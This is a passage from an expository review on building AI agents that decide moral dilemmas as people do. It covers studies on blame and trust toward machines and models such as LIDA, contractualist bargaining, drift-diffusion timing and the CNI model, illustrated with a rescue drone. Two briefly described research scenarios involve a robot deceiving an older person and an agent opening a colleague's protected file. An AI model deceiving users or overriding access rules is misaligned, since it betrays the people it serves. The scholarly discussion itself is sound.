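Researchers have already used these choices to train machine-learning models. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, warn that a machine built this way may take on whatever influenced people when they answered. They name mental load and emotional engagement as the most common influences. The evidence on load is weaker than this suggests. In the experiment they cite, by Greene and colleagues, load made people slower to accept a sacrifice but no less likely to accept one.

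Their own experiments varied time and viewpoint instead. In the first, 807 Americans decided whether a car should kill its one passenger or one pedestrian. Those told to answer within five seconds sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those who had 30 seconds. But the researchers excluded 198 people, some for answering too slowly in the hurried group and others for answering too quickly in the unhurried one. This removed naturally quick people from only one group, so the groups may have differed in more than the time they had.

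A later laboratory experiment in Denmark avoided this problem by keeping all 128 participants. Each made 84 choices, imagining themselves as an observer, a passenger and a pedestrian in turn. The numbers of passengers and pedestrians varied.

| Percentage of choices that sacrificed the pedestrians | Up to 60 seconds | Under 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| As a pedestrian | 43 | 32 |
| As an observer | 50 | 39 |
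| As a passenger | 58 | 55 |

Viewpoint mattered more than time. Taking the passenger's place instead of the pedestrian's raised the figure by 15 points when people had time and by 23 when they were hurried. Frank and colleagues conclude that people follow rules when they answer quickly and choose to save the most lives when they answer slowly. Their first experiment can't show that, because one person died whichever option participants chose, and Rehren's review found almost no average effect of this kind. But even if their explanation is wrong, a model trained on answers from people who mostly imagined themselves in the car would protect passengers more than one trained on answers from people who imagined being the pedestrian.

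### Whether people judge machines by the same standard

Even perfect data on what people choose might not show what they want a machine to do. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies, which found that people did not want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because they thought that machines lack a complete mind. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two driving experiments, one about sacrificing a pedestrian (254 participants) and one about sacrificing the driver (269 participants). In both, people preferred to leave the decision to a human driver, and they generally preferred the utilitarian choice.

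If a machine does have to decide, people may expect something different from it than from a human. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed a robot more than a human for not doing so. They blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, even though they generally thought the sacrifice was permissible.

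Malle and Scheutz (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, replicated the asymmetry in blame in three more studies. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found in two experiments that Japanese and American participants blamed robots more for failing to step in. Malle and Scheutz took part in all of this work, so results from other laboratories are important, but those results conflict.

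Cassioli, Angioletti and Balconi (2023), in *Machine and human agents in moral dilemmas*, had 34 participants judge humans and machines that acted or did nothing. Participants were more accepting of action by humans and inaction by machines, roughly the opposite of Malle's result. The researchers also recorded brain waves, heart rhythm and skin conductance. When participants rated the emotional impact of a machine's decision, fast brain rhythms became more synchronised, but this doesn't tell us what they felt. With so few people and so many measures, some differences could be due to chance.

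Larger studies disagree too. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), Yuyan Zhang and colleagues found that people judged an AI's behaviour in a trolley case more immoral and more blameworthy than a human's, whichever option it took. In the three studies of *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Meier, Wylie and Laham found that blame depended on whether the agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was a machine. But in *Road Rage Against the Machine* (2026), Chu, Liu and colleagues reported a bias towards blaming driverless cars, and found the same bias in language models.

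Some of the disagreement may arise because the researchers asked different questions. In *AI in the Sky*, more than 80% of participants said the agent should launch a missile, whether the agent was a human drone pilot or one of two artificial agents, but they blamed the humans and machines differently. The researchers suggest that people see a pilot more readily than a machine as part of a chain of command, which can justify the pilot's actions. So people can want the same action from a human and a machine and still judge them differently afterwards.

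Whether people want the same choice from a human and a robot also depends on the dilemma. *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* found that people wanted both to act in the switch dilemma, but in the footbridge dilemma fewer participants thought a human should act than thought a robot should. Perhaps people excuse a human who can't bear to push a man to his death, but see no reason to excuse a robot because they don't expect it to find pushing unbearable.

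Small changes in wording can also change the result. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) describes stories in which an action had a good or bad effect. At first, participants held humans more responsible for bad effects than for good ones. After the researchers removed descriptions of what the agent was thinking and clarified the question, participants gave both humans and robots more praise and saw more intention when the effects were good. These stories were not dilemmas, but many dilemma studies also use short stories that describe a robot as "deciding" something.

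A designer therefore can't look up a general rule for what people will accept from a machine. The safest conclusion is that many people would rather have a human decide. The designer would have to run a test with the hospital's own agent, in that hospital, to find out whether people would blame it more for diverting the fumes or for leaving them alone.

### Whether distrust carries over to machines

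Everett, Pizarro and Crockett found in 2016 that people tend to trust someone less for choosing to sacrifice one person to save several. According to the Oxford Martin School, they ran nine experiments with more than 2,400 participants. Other research groups have since found the same pattern. If this pattern applies to machines, people could expect a robot to make the sacrifice and then distrust it for doing so.

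In the first study of *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), 1,008 people in Britain read advice from either two humans or two AI systems. One adviser recommended a sacrifice for the greater good, and the other rejected one because killing is wrong. Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human advisers, even when both gave the same advice.

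In cases like the crying baby, participants had less trust in advisers who recommended the sacrifice than in those who rejected it. In cases like the fumes, where about 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice themselves, they had more trust in advisers who recommended it. After the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, recommending the sacrifice reduced trust in both kinds of case. They found no clear sign that the reduction differed between human and AI advisers.

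In the second study, with 1,030 people, it did less damage to the AI. Participants were more surprised when the AI rejected a sacrifice than when a human did. So the distrust seems to carry over to machines, though perhaps in a weaker form. But these advisers only made recommendations, and they explained why. People may feel differently about a machine that diverts the fumes itself without explanation.

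How a designer could reduce the distrust depends on its cause. Myers and Everett describe work by Turpin and colleagues in which people saw those who accept sacrifices as less predictable and less moral, but the difference disappeared when the researchers made those who accept sacrifices seem more predictable. If unpredictability is the main cause, the hospital could publish the agent's rule in advance. But people may also distrust someone who accepts sacrifices because they think she cares less about others. Everett and colleagues found that people distrusted such a person less if she said the decision had been very hard. A designer could program the agent to pause before it acts, but the pause wouldn't show that the agent cared about the patient.

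### For and against copying people

One argument for copying human choices is that it makes an agent easier to predict. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* notes that people can predict one another partly because they know their community's norms. Nurses could work more safely around an agent that followed norms they already knew. This supports copying widely shared choices, but it counts against copying how people reach them, because an agent whose decisions fluctuated randomly, as people's do, would be hard to predict even for someone who knew it well.

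Another argument for following people's choices is legitimacy. The patients never agreed to live or die by the designer's moral theory, and philosophers don't agree on one. A rule based on what people choose at least gives the public some say. However, the designer still decides how to ask them. Frank and colleagues recommend making everyone answer either quickly or slowly, and note that a manufacturer who wanted more rule-based answers could shorten the time allowed. If that works, the manufacturer can choose the result and still present it as the public's decision.

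The main argument against copying people is that their choices depend on things that shouldn't matter. In one of Frank and colleagues' experiments, with 302 people, moving the passenger from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian rather than the passenger. The car drove itself, so the passenger had no more control in one seat than in the other. The effect of viewpoint is harder to dismiss as irrelevant, since pedestrians have a real interest in not being run over. The researchers suggest balancing the answers of everyone the decision affects, which would correct for viewpoint but not for the effect of the seat.

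People also disagree, and collecting more answers doesn't remove the disagreement. If 55% of people favour diverting the fumes, an agent that always diverts them overrides the other 45%. One person can also want incompatible things. Frank and colleagues cite research by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people favoured cars that minimise deaths, but preferred a car for themselves that would protect them and their families.

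How much these objections matter depends on what the agent is for. An agent choosing for an unconscious patient should try to choose as he would, however unusual his values are. A simulator that trains hospital staff for a night like the watchman's should hesitate and make mistakes as people do, because the staff will work with people who do. The agent that controls the real ventilation has no such reason to copy people's mistakes.

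## Building the decision process into an agent

An agent that only has to make the choices people make needs far fewer parts than one that also has to hesitate and make amends as they do. Suppose a rescue drone has promised an injured walker that it will come back for her. On its way back to her, it receives a report of three other people stranded higher up the mountain. It has only enough power to bring people down from one of the two places, so it can rescue the three only by breaking its promise. Anyone it leaves behind will probably die in the night.

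The table divides such a decision into nine parts.

| Part | Input | Output | Typical failure | Needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the options | Facts about the situation | A list of possible actions | Overlooks a third option | Choices |
| Estimate outcomes | Each option | Likely effects on each person | Leaves out people or later effects | Choices |
| Register norms and promises | Rules and past commitments | The duties each option would break | Applies a rule to a case it wasn't meant for | Choices |
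| Assign aversion | The act itself | A penalty | Penalises a harmless act that looks like a harmful one | Choices |
| Weigh | Outcomes, duties and penalties | A balance of support | Gives a reason the wrong weight | Choices |
| Stop at a threshold | The balance as it changes | One option, and the time taken | Stops too soon or never | Timing and doubt |
| Commit | The chosen option | An intention | Wavers, or carries on regardless | Persistence |
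| Monitor | New information | A signal to reconsider | Misses important news or reacts to trivial news | Changes of mind |
| Repair | Duties left unmet | Explanation, apology or amends | Treats a broken promise as settled | Aftermath |

The first five parts are enough to match people's choices in a standard experiment. For that purpose alone, norms and aversion could be combined into a single number, because each makes an option less attractive. But they should respond differently when circumstances change. If the walker radios that she has found shelter and no longer needs the drone, the promise lapses, but a penalty for knocking somebody off a ledge should stay.

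### Options and outcomes

Unlike volunteers in most experiments, the drone has to find its own options, and the best one may not be either of the obvious two. It could drop a heated blanket to the walker on its way to the others, or ask its base to send a second aircraft.

Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, describe how such ideas could arise in LIDA, a software model of human thinking that repeats a cycle of sensing, attending and acting several times a second. Following the psychologist William James, they divide deliberation among small programs called proposers, objectors and supporters. In their example, an agent is thirsty. One proposer suggests orange juice, and an objector objects that it is sweet. Another proposer suggests beer, but it is too early in the day. A supporter then adds that orange juice is more nutritious,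 and the agent chooses it when there are no further objections.

A third option can therefore enter the deliberation at any point. But LIDA draws its possible actions from stored templates, so a drone with no template for dropping supplies would probably not propose dropping the blanket.

The agent also has to predict the results of each option, but it can't predict everything. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes a trade-off between breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of people or groups the agent represents plus the number of links between them, and depth is how many steps ahead it looks. If the drone represents all four people separately and any two of them could affect each other, there are six links, so the breadth is 4 + 6 = 10. If it treats the three as one group, the breadth falls to 2 + 1 = 3, which leaves more computing power for looking ahead.

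If an agent in this model groups people, it must treat everyone in the group identically. A drone that had merged the three could not plan to bring down one and leave the others, which would be a serious fault if two turned out to be dead. Kanwal and colleagues also warn that systems trained to imitate human judgments may inherit the limits of human thinking. Those limits probably belong in a training simulator, but there is no reason to build them into the drone.

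### Whether a promise still binds

An agent can easily store the rule "keep your promises", but recognising when a promise no longer binds is much harder, because people don't list every exception when they make a promise.

Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, propose that people handle exceptions to rules by considering what the rules are for. On their theory, the ideal moral decision is the one that rational people would agree to if everyone affected could bargain over it. Real bargaining takes too long, so people use quicker substitutes. They may imagine what the others would agree to, weigh everyone's welfare, or follow a rule that usually gives much the same result as bargaining.

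The Nash bargaining solution is a common way to define the result of an ideal bargain. It multiplies together what each person gains compared with having no agreement, and picks the option with the largest product. Levine and colleagues give the example of ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the most money, $20, but the first person gains nothing, so the product is 0. Giving each person five tokens produces gains of $5 and $10, whose product, 50, is the largest possible.

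They also describe an experiment on imagined bargaining, in which someone can earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour can't be reached. Participants found this acceptable if the painter gave the neighbour enough of the money that the neighbour would have agreed. Imagined bargaining explained their judgments better than either a fixed rule about other people's property or a calculation of total welfare.

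The drone could use the same method to decide whether its promise still holds. If the walker were only cold and uncomfortable, she would presumably agree to wait while it rescued three people who were dying. If waiting would kill her, she would gain nothing by agreeing, and the bargain would fail. But the answer changes if the imagined bargain takes place before anyone sets out. Four people who did not know where they would be stranded might all prefer a drone that went to the three, since each would have a three-in-four chance of being one of them. The designer therefore has to choose when the bargain takes place, and that choice may determine whom the drone rescues.

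Levine and colleagues also acknowledge that bargaining favours people with good alternatives, so it can justify a very low wage for a worker with no other offer. They leave out the duty to provide for one's children, which they think probably didn't come from negotiation. The duty Sartre's student had to his mother may fall outside the theory for the same reason.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, apply the theory to artificial agents. Their agent would choose how to think about a case as well as what to do. For each method m, it would estimate the average value of

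∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)

and use the method with the highest result. Here xₘ is the arrangement that the method arrives at, Δuᵢ is how much person i gains from it, and ∏ means that the agent multiplies everyone's gains together. C is the cost of using the method, including computing and the effort of asking people what they want. Following a rule costs little, so it suits routine cases. A simulated negotiation is worth its cost when the agent is unsure what people would gain or lose and a lot depends on the answer.

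The formula would be awkward to program because it subtracts a cost from the product of everyone's gains. If the designer doubled the numbers that represent those gains, the product would become 4 times as large with two people and 16 times as large with four. The designer would therefore have to weigh gains against costs differently depending on the number of people involved.

The researchers prompted four language models in four ways. They gave a model no guidance, told it to find and apply a rule, told it to simulate a negotiation, or told it to choose between those two methods based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. The 240 test cases involved decisions that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open the protected file of a colleague it can't contact. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. In the 120 easy cases, it would benefit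 only the rule-breaker, and only slightly.

The models were nearly perfect on the easy cases whatever the prompt. On the hard cases, applying a rule took little text but often gave the wrong answer, while simulating a negotiation was almost always right but took the most text. Models that could choose their method fell between the two in accuracy and amount of text, and the smallest model seemed to gain the most from the choice.

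This support is weaker than it looks, because the researchers set the correct answers themselves, based on what a bargain would produce. A model that simulated a bargain was therefore following the procedure behind the answer key. The hard cases also weren't genuine dilemmas, because breaking the rule would benefit the person it protected too. The walker would not benefit if the drone broke its promise, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle her case.

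### Aversion without feeling

Some acts repel people whatever their outcomes, and a designer can reproduce the effect of this repulsion in an agent with a numerical penalty. If a rescue drone could save three people only by knocking a climber off a ledge with the downdraught from its rotors, the designer could subtract the value of the climber's life from the value of the rescue, and then subtract a further penalty for the act itself. The penalty would make the drone less likely to do it, without implying that the drone feels anything.

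LIDA uses numbers in roughly this way. Each of its "feelings" is of a particular kind, such as distress or relief, and has a strength that is always positive or always negative. When the agent attends to a feeling that is also part of an action's stored context, it becomes more or less likely to take that action. Wallach and colleagues make feelings LIDA's only source of motivation. This gives feelings too large a role if they are emotions as psychologists usually measure them, because the emotions people report poorly predict their answers to dilemmas. The design is more plausible if "feeling" just means a positive or negative value.

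LIDA grew out of IDA, a program that finds new postings for US sailors. When Wallach and colleagues described LIDA's design, programmers had built only parts of it, and nobody had tested it on moral dilemmas. They accept that no one can tell whether it would show enough moral judgment until someone builds and tests it.

Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, give emotion a different job. Their robot would store past cases together with the action that each of three ethical frameworks recommends: utilitarianism, Kant's theory, and Ross's list of duties, any of which can give way to a more important one. When the frameworks disagree, the robot's simulated emotions, and its estimate of what the people around it feel, would determine which framework it follows. It would calculate its level of empathy, for example, as

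empathy = a(β − θ)

where β is how strongly the situation tends to produce empathy, θ is the robot's threshold, and a is a number from 0 to 1 for how necessary an empathic response is.

Choosing a whole framework seems riskier than adding up reasons. A small rise in simulated empathy could switch the drone from a utilitarian framework to a Kantian one, and the drone might then ignore the number of people on the mountain. If it weighed reasons instead, the same rise would only give the promise slightly more weight. Using one framework at a time also makes compromise harder, and people do compromise when a dilemma allows it.

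Arkin and colleagues planned to try their robot on milder problems, such as whether to lose a game to a child on purpose, or whether to deceive an older person to reduce their frustration while learning to sort pills. They intended to compare the robot's choices with those of 100 to 200 members of the public and with the advice of ethics experts, but they described the project at an early stage and reported no results.

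Another approach combines the agent's preferences, its good and bad past experiences, ethical rules and its current emotional state into a single signal for each option. Its designers demonstrated it with an agent that must decide whether to stop its car for a pedestrian. They supplied the rules and past experiences themselves, so the demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but not that people would make the same choice.

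### Weights learned from people's choices

Whatever form the reasons take, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, estimated the weights from people's answers on the Moral Machine, the website about driverless cars. They described each outcome by 18 abstract features, such as being young, old or a doctor. To value an outcome, the model multiplies the number of characters with each feature by the weight of that feature and adds up the results. If U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, the probability that a person chooses to swerve is

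P = 1 / (1 + exp(−U))

The accumulation model gives the same curve for someone who starts midway between the boundaries, with va/s² in place of U. An agent that only has to reproduce how often people choose each option can therefore calculate the probability without simulating the accumulation.

Kim and colleagues also assumed that a person's weights resemble those of a group, such as people in the same country, and that related weights are correlated. In their example, a culture that values infants highly probably values pregnancy highly too. With these assumptions, the model can produce a reasonable estimate of someone's weights from only a few answers.

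To test the model, they drew samples of 4 to 128 people from a dataset of 130,000 decisions by 10,000 people. They fitted the model to each sampled person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. Its predictions improved as the samples grew, unlike those of a model that treated each person in isolation and so learned nothing about one person from another. The full model was also more accurate than versions that gave everyone the same weights.

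In a separate analysis of 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans, people took longer when the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to 50%, as we would expect if they were accumulating support. But the formula produces only a probability, so an agent that used it would answer hard questions as quickly as easy ones.

The drone could not learn how much its promise counts from any amount of Moral Machine data, because none of the accidents involves a promise. The model also adds the same amount for every extra person with a given feature, so it would poorly fit the judgments of someone who would break a rule only to save a nation.

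### When to stop deliberating

Suppose each life counts 0.4 and the promise 0.5, both invented numbers. Diverting then scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and returning scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. If the drone picked the higher score, it would always divert.

To waver as a person might, the drone could use the difference between the scores, 0.3, as its drift rate. Suppose it returns if the balance of support falls to 0 and diverts if the balance reaches a threshold of 2, with a noise level of 1. If it starts midway, at 1, the probability that it diverts is

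1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × 2)) = 0.65

Now suppose it starts at 0.7, because it has promised to return and is already on its way. The probability falls to

(1 − exp(−2 × 0.3 × 0.7)) / (1 − exp(−2 × 0.3 × 2)) = 0.343 / 0.699 = 0.49

The reasons are the same as before, but the drone now diverts 49% of the time. A designer who cared only about choices could get the same rate by lowering U from 0.6 to −0.04 in the formula for P, but would lose the starting bias's effect on timing. Starting at 0.7, the drone takes 0.74 units of time on average to return and 1.14 to divert, so it looks more reluctant to break its promise.

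The drone could also report doubt based on how long it took to decide, because decisions tend to be slower when the reasons are nearly equal. It couldn't use the final balance, which is always 0 or 2 when the drone stops.

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, in *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions*, built an agent that wavers because its attention shifts. At each step, it attends either to reaching its goal or to respecting its constraints, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. It then adds each option's advantage on that point to that option's running total. It stops when one total reaches a threshold, or after a set number of steps.

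An agent with shifting attention can favour a compromise in cases where an averaging agent can't. Suppose three roads score 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for speed and 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for safety. Whatever weights an averaging agent gives to speed and safety, the middle road scores 1/3, and at least one of the others scores at least as high. People tend to choose the middle option in such cases.

The researchers compared the shifting-attention agent with the averaging agent in 100 simulated grid worlds, where each had to reach a goal without breaking rules about where and how it could move. The shifting-attention agent took shorter routes and broke fewer rules. The researchers then asked 185 people to choose between roads that were each scored for speed and safety. At every setting they tried, the shifting-attention agent's routes were closer to people's than the averaging agent's were, and they were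 closest when it gave 80% of its attention to the constraints.

This is one of the few designs that its creators have compared with human choices, but the choices were mild, and none required leaving anyone to die. Each person also answered questions about only a few junctions, and the researchers built the "human" routes by chaining together answers from many people. The study therefore doesn't show that any one person would drive that way from start to finish.

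LIDA has a different stopping rule. A proposal starts a timer, and if the timer runs out, the agent will probably carry out the proposal. An objection stops and resets the timer, while a supporting argument or a new proposal starts it again. The agent could go back and forth forever. To reduce this risk, Wallach and colleagues make each argument less likely to recur and shorten the timer after every restart.

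If the timer first ran for 10 seconds and each restart shortened it by 10%, then after 34 restarts it would be shorter than one of LIDA's 0.3-second cycles. An objection would then hardly ever arrive in time, so the drone would probably act on whichever proposal was current. This kind of impatience ensures that the agent decides, but it doesn't favour the option with the better reasons.

### Keeping or dropping an intention

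Once the drone has diverted, it shouldn't keep reconsidering. If it repeated the noisy decision every minute from a midway start, with no new information, consecutive decisions would differ 46% of the time, and it might use up its power flying back and forth.

Software designers can prevent this by giving an agent intentions as well as beliefs and goals. An intention is a goal the agent has committed to pursuing until some condition is met. The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described three such conditions in 1991. Under blind commitment, the agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. Under single-minded commitment, it also drops the intention if it no longer believes it can achieve it. Under open-minded commitment, it keeps the intention until it either believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal.

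Suppose the drone is on its way to the three when a sensor shows that only one of them is alive. Diverting now scores 0.4 and returning still scores 0.9. The drone has enough power to turn back, but whether it does depends on its commitment rule and on how the designer worded the intention.

| Commitment | Intention: "bring down three living people" | Intention: "bring down any survivors" |
|---|---|---|
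| Blind | Carries on, and may never stop searching | Carries on |
| Single-minded | Can turn back, since it can no longer succeed | Carries on, since it can still succeed |
| Open-minded | Can turn back | Can turn back if it weighs the options again and drops the goal |

Under single-minded commitment, whether the drone turns back depends on which of two descriptions of the same flight is used. Open-minded commitment lets it turn back under either description, but doesn't specify when it should check whether its goal is still worth having.

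The monitor has to do that by picking out news that could change the decision. With these numbers, even one death among the three would lower the score for diverting from 1.2 to 0.8, below 0.9, so the drone should reconsider. If it learned instead that a fourth person had joined the group, it could ignore the news when choosing where to go.

These rules determine when an agent may reconsider, but not how attached it is to its choice when it does. To imitate attachment, the designer could have the drone weigh the options again from a starting point that favours what it is already doing. With one survivor, the drift is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. The table uses the same boundaries as before, so the drone turns back at 0 and carries on at 2.

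| Starting point | Chance of turning back |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no attachment) | 73% |
| 1.3 | 58% |
| 1.6 | 38% |

Another way to imitate attachment is to add a bonus to the score of whatever the drone is doing. With a bonus of 0.3 and a midway start, the drone would turn back 60% of the time, almost the same as with a starting point of 1.3. The two methods differ if the designer makes the drone more careful by doubling the distance between the boundaries. It would then turn back 83% of the time with the start kept 0.3 above the midpoint, but only 69% with the bonus, which works like an extra reason. The human evidence doesn't show which method is closer to emotional commitment.

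People may also protect a choice by changing what they believe, as in a coherence shift. A drone that copied this would trust the sensor less once it had decided to divert. That might be useful in a simulator, but a working drone should keep its estimate of who is alive separate from its preference for either option.

### Repairing what the choice left undone

If the drone diverts and brings down the three, it has still broken its promise to the walker. In a plain system of weights, the 0.5 for the promise has no further effect once the drone has chosen, so nothing prompts the drone to help her. The designer can fix this by having the drone record which duties it has failed to meet, who has a claim on it, and what it can still do for them. The drone could tell the walker that it isn't coming, pass her position to other rescuers, and go back for her if it has power to spare.

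That would reproduce some of what people do about moral residue, but not their guilt. The drone could apologise by saying what it did and why, without claiming that it felt bad.

Arkin and colleagues describe an earlier component, the ethical adaptor, that uses a mathematical model of guilt for a different purpose. When the robot does something that should produce guilt, the adaptor changes its behaviour so that the robot is less likely to do it again. Arkin and another colleague had run the adaptor in simulations.

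This makes sense after a mistake, but after a dilemma the drone could learn the wrong lesson. Suppose diverting was the better choice, and each broken promise raises the weight of promises by 0.1. After four such rescues, a promise would weigh 0.9 instead of 0.5. Returning would then score 1.3 against 1.2 for diverting, and a drone that picked the higher score would leave the next three people to die. It would be safer to change the promise, so that the drone tells the next walker it will come back unless more people need it elsewhere.

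## Testing the agent against human decisions

To test whether an agent decides as people do, the designer has to give it and a group of people the same dilemma, compare the answers, and then see how the answers change when the dilemma changes. A single dilemma isn't enough because, if 44% of the people accept the sacrifice, very different agents can accept it on 44% of their runs.

### How the CNI model separates the reasons

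The CNI model uses four versions of each dilemma. In an example from *Beyond Trolleyology*, you run a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student who volunteers there has caught a rare, contagious virus. She would survive the virus, but the only drug that stops it from spreading would kill her because she has an immune deficiency. In one version, the virus is deadly to children and old people, so giving her the drug does more good than harm. In another, it only causes stomach cramps, so the drug does more harm than good. In both versions, the norm against killing forbids giving her the drug.

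In the other two versions, the student will die unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment, which could spread the virus. The norm of saving lives requires you to act. Sending her home does more good than harm if other people would only get cramps, and more harm than good if the virus could kill them. The story draws on the case of Kent Brantly, an American doctor who caught Ebola in Liberia in 2014 and whose return home for treatment caused a heated debate.

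The model describes each answer in three steps. C is the probability that the answer follows the consequences. If it doesn't, N is the probability that it follows the norm. If it follows neither, I is the probability that the person does nothing. The probability that she acts without following either the consequences or the norm is therefore

R = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

and the probability that she acts in each version is

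- C + R when a norm forbids the act and its benefits exceed its costs
- R when a norm forbids the act and its costs exceed its benefits
- C + (1 − C)N + R when a norm requires the act and its benefits exceed its costs
- (1 − C)N + R when a norm requires the act and its costs exceed its benefits

The table applies these formulas to four invented agents. The last four columns show how often each one acts.

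| Agent | C | N | I | Forbidden, more good than harm | Forbidden, more harm than good | Required, more good than harm | Required, more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to consequences and norms | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 44% | 14% | 79% | 49% |
| Ignores norms, prefers inaction | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 44% | 14% | 44% | 14% |
| Ignores consequences | 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 44% | 44% | 94% | 94% |
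| Ignores both | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 44% | 44% | 44% | 44% |

All four agents agree on the first version, which has the same structure as the footbridge and switch cases. A designer who tested only dilemmas like those could not tell the agents apart.

Researchers calculate C, N and I from the percentages. When the norm forbids the act, the agent in the top row acts 30 points more often if the benefits exceed the costs (44 − 14), so C is 0.3. The difference is also 30 points when the norm requires the act (79 − 49). If the two differences were far apart, the model would fit badly. When the costs exceed the benefits, the agent acts 35 points more often if the norm requires the act than if it forbids it (49 − 14). That difference equals (1 − C)N, so N is 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. Since R is 0.14, I must be 0.6. Real answers are noisy, so researchers use software to find the values of C, N and I that predict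 percentages closest to the four observed ones.

Process dissociation, the model's predecessor, uses only dilemmas in which a norm forbids the act. It estimates a utilitarian tendency, U, and a deontological tendency, D. In the table, U is again the 30-point difference between the first two versions. D is the chance of refusing when U doesn't decide the answer, or 0.56/0.7 = 0.8. The top two agents get the same scores, even though one follows norms and the other mostly prefers to do nothing. The agent that prefers inaction would leave the student to die in more than half of its runs, even when sending her home risked only stomach cramps for others.

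### What the scores can hide

Quinlan and Cohen's objection that the CNI model makes no allowance for mistakes also applies to process dissociation. Suppose someone always means to follow the norm but does the opposite by mistake 20% of the time. She acts in 20% of the cases where the norm forbids acting and in 80% of those where it requires acting. The CNI model would give her an N of 0.6, as if she ignored norms in 40% of cases.

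*Beyond Trolleyology* describes the model as a summary of people's answers, with no claim about the thinking behind them. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it also means that an agent could match human scores without deciding as people do. To distinguish slips from indifference, the designer could ask people to check their answers. Checking should reduce slips but not indifference.

The order of the steps also matters. If the model put the norm step first, the percentages for the top agent would give N = 0.35 and C = 0.46 instead of N = 0.5 and C = 0.3. The agent would then seem more sensitive to consequences than to norms, the opposite of what the usual order suggests. Both orders fit the data equally well, so the data can't show which is right. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that the findings of the original CNI studies held up when researchers swapped C and N. Still, a designer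 should use the same order when comparing people and agents, and look at the four percentages as well.

The model fails for some agents. An agent that always did whatever had the best consequences would have a C of 1, so its answers would provide no information about N or I. An alternative, the CAN algorithm, avoids this problem by taking differences between the percentages, but its scores for consequences, norms and action tend to be correlated with one another.

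Matching one person is harder than matching a group. *CAN Algorithm* notes that the original set of 24 dilemmas is too small for reliable individual scores. Each person gives only six answers per version, so an estimate of C for someone whose true value is 0.3 would typically be off by about 0.18. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures, describes a later set of 48 dilemmas, which would reduce that error to about 0.13.

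People's responses to moral dilemmas also change over time. In a study that tested American online workers twice, a month apart, the correlation between their two scores was 0.81 for sensitivity to consequences (C) and 0.84 for sensitivity to norms (N), but only 0.41 for preference for inaction (I). We can't expect an agent to predict a person's preference for inaction much better than the person's own earlier answers do.

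### What dilemmas measure

Even perfect scores would apply only to the kind of dilemma tested. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway and Kahane agree that an answer to a trolley case doesn't reveal the reasons behind it, but they disagree about what such cases are useful for.

Conway thinks dilemmas are still useful for studying the processes behind a choice, provided that researchers look at patterns of answers. People with psychopathic traits accept more sacrifices, but not because they care more about the greater good. Process dissociation and the CNI model show that they are less sensitive both to harm and to outcomes. People who care a lot about being moral are more sensitive to both. In standard dilemmas, these two tendencies push their answers in opposite directions, so most of the difference between them and other people disappears.

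Kahane doubts that trolley cases deserve so much attention. Philippa Foot used the case to test principles and thought it obvious that one should divert the trolley, so for her it wasn't a dilemma. Kahane adds that people face many other dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise that will harm someone else or pay for a private school that other parents can't afford. He cites an analysis of 100,000 moral dilemmas from an internet forum, few of which even remotely resembled a trolley case. Conway replies that police officers, judges, teachers and military commanders regularly harm some people for a wider benefit.

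How useful trolley cases are as a test depends on the agent's job. A hospital agent that controls the ventilation might have to choose between one patient and three. A rescue drone has to decide whether to break a promise, and good scores on trolley cases do little to predict how it would decide.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) makes a different objection. It argues that researchers who use the Moral Machine's survey of driverless-car accidents as a benchmark (a dataset with a way of scoring performance on it) treat what people prefer as if it were what is right. An agent's score then measures how closely it agrees with average opinion, not whether it acts ethically. This is a strong objection to calling a high scorer "ethical", but not to using people's answers to test whether an agent decides as people do.

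### What people say and what they do

Most human data come from people who know their answers have no consequences. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) showed that people can decide differently when they believe the consequences are real. Given the choice to divert a shock from five mice to one, 34% left the five to be shocked in the hypothetical case, but only 16% did when a fake shock seemed real. An agent trained on the hypothetical answers would leave the five to be shocked about twice as often as people who believe the shock is real.

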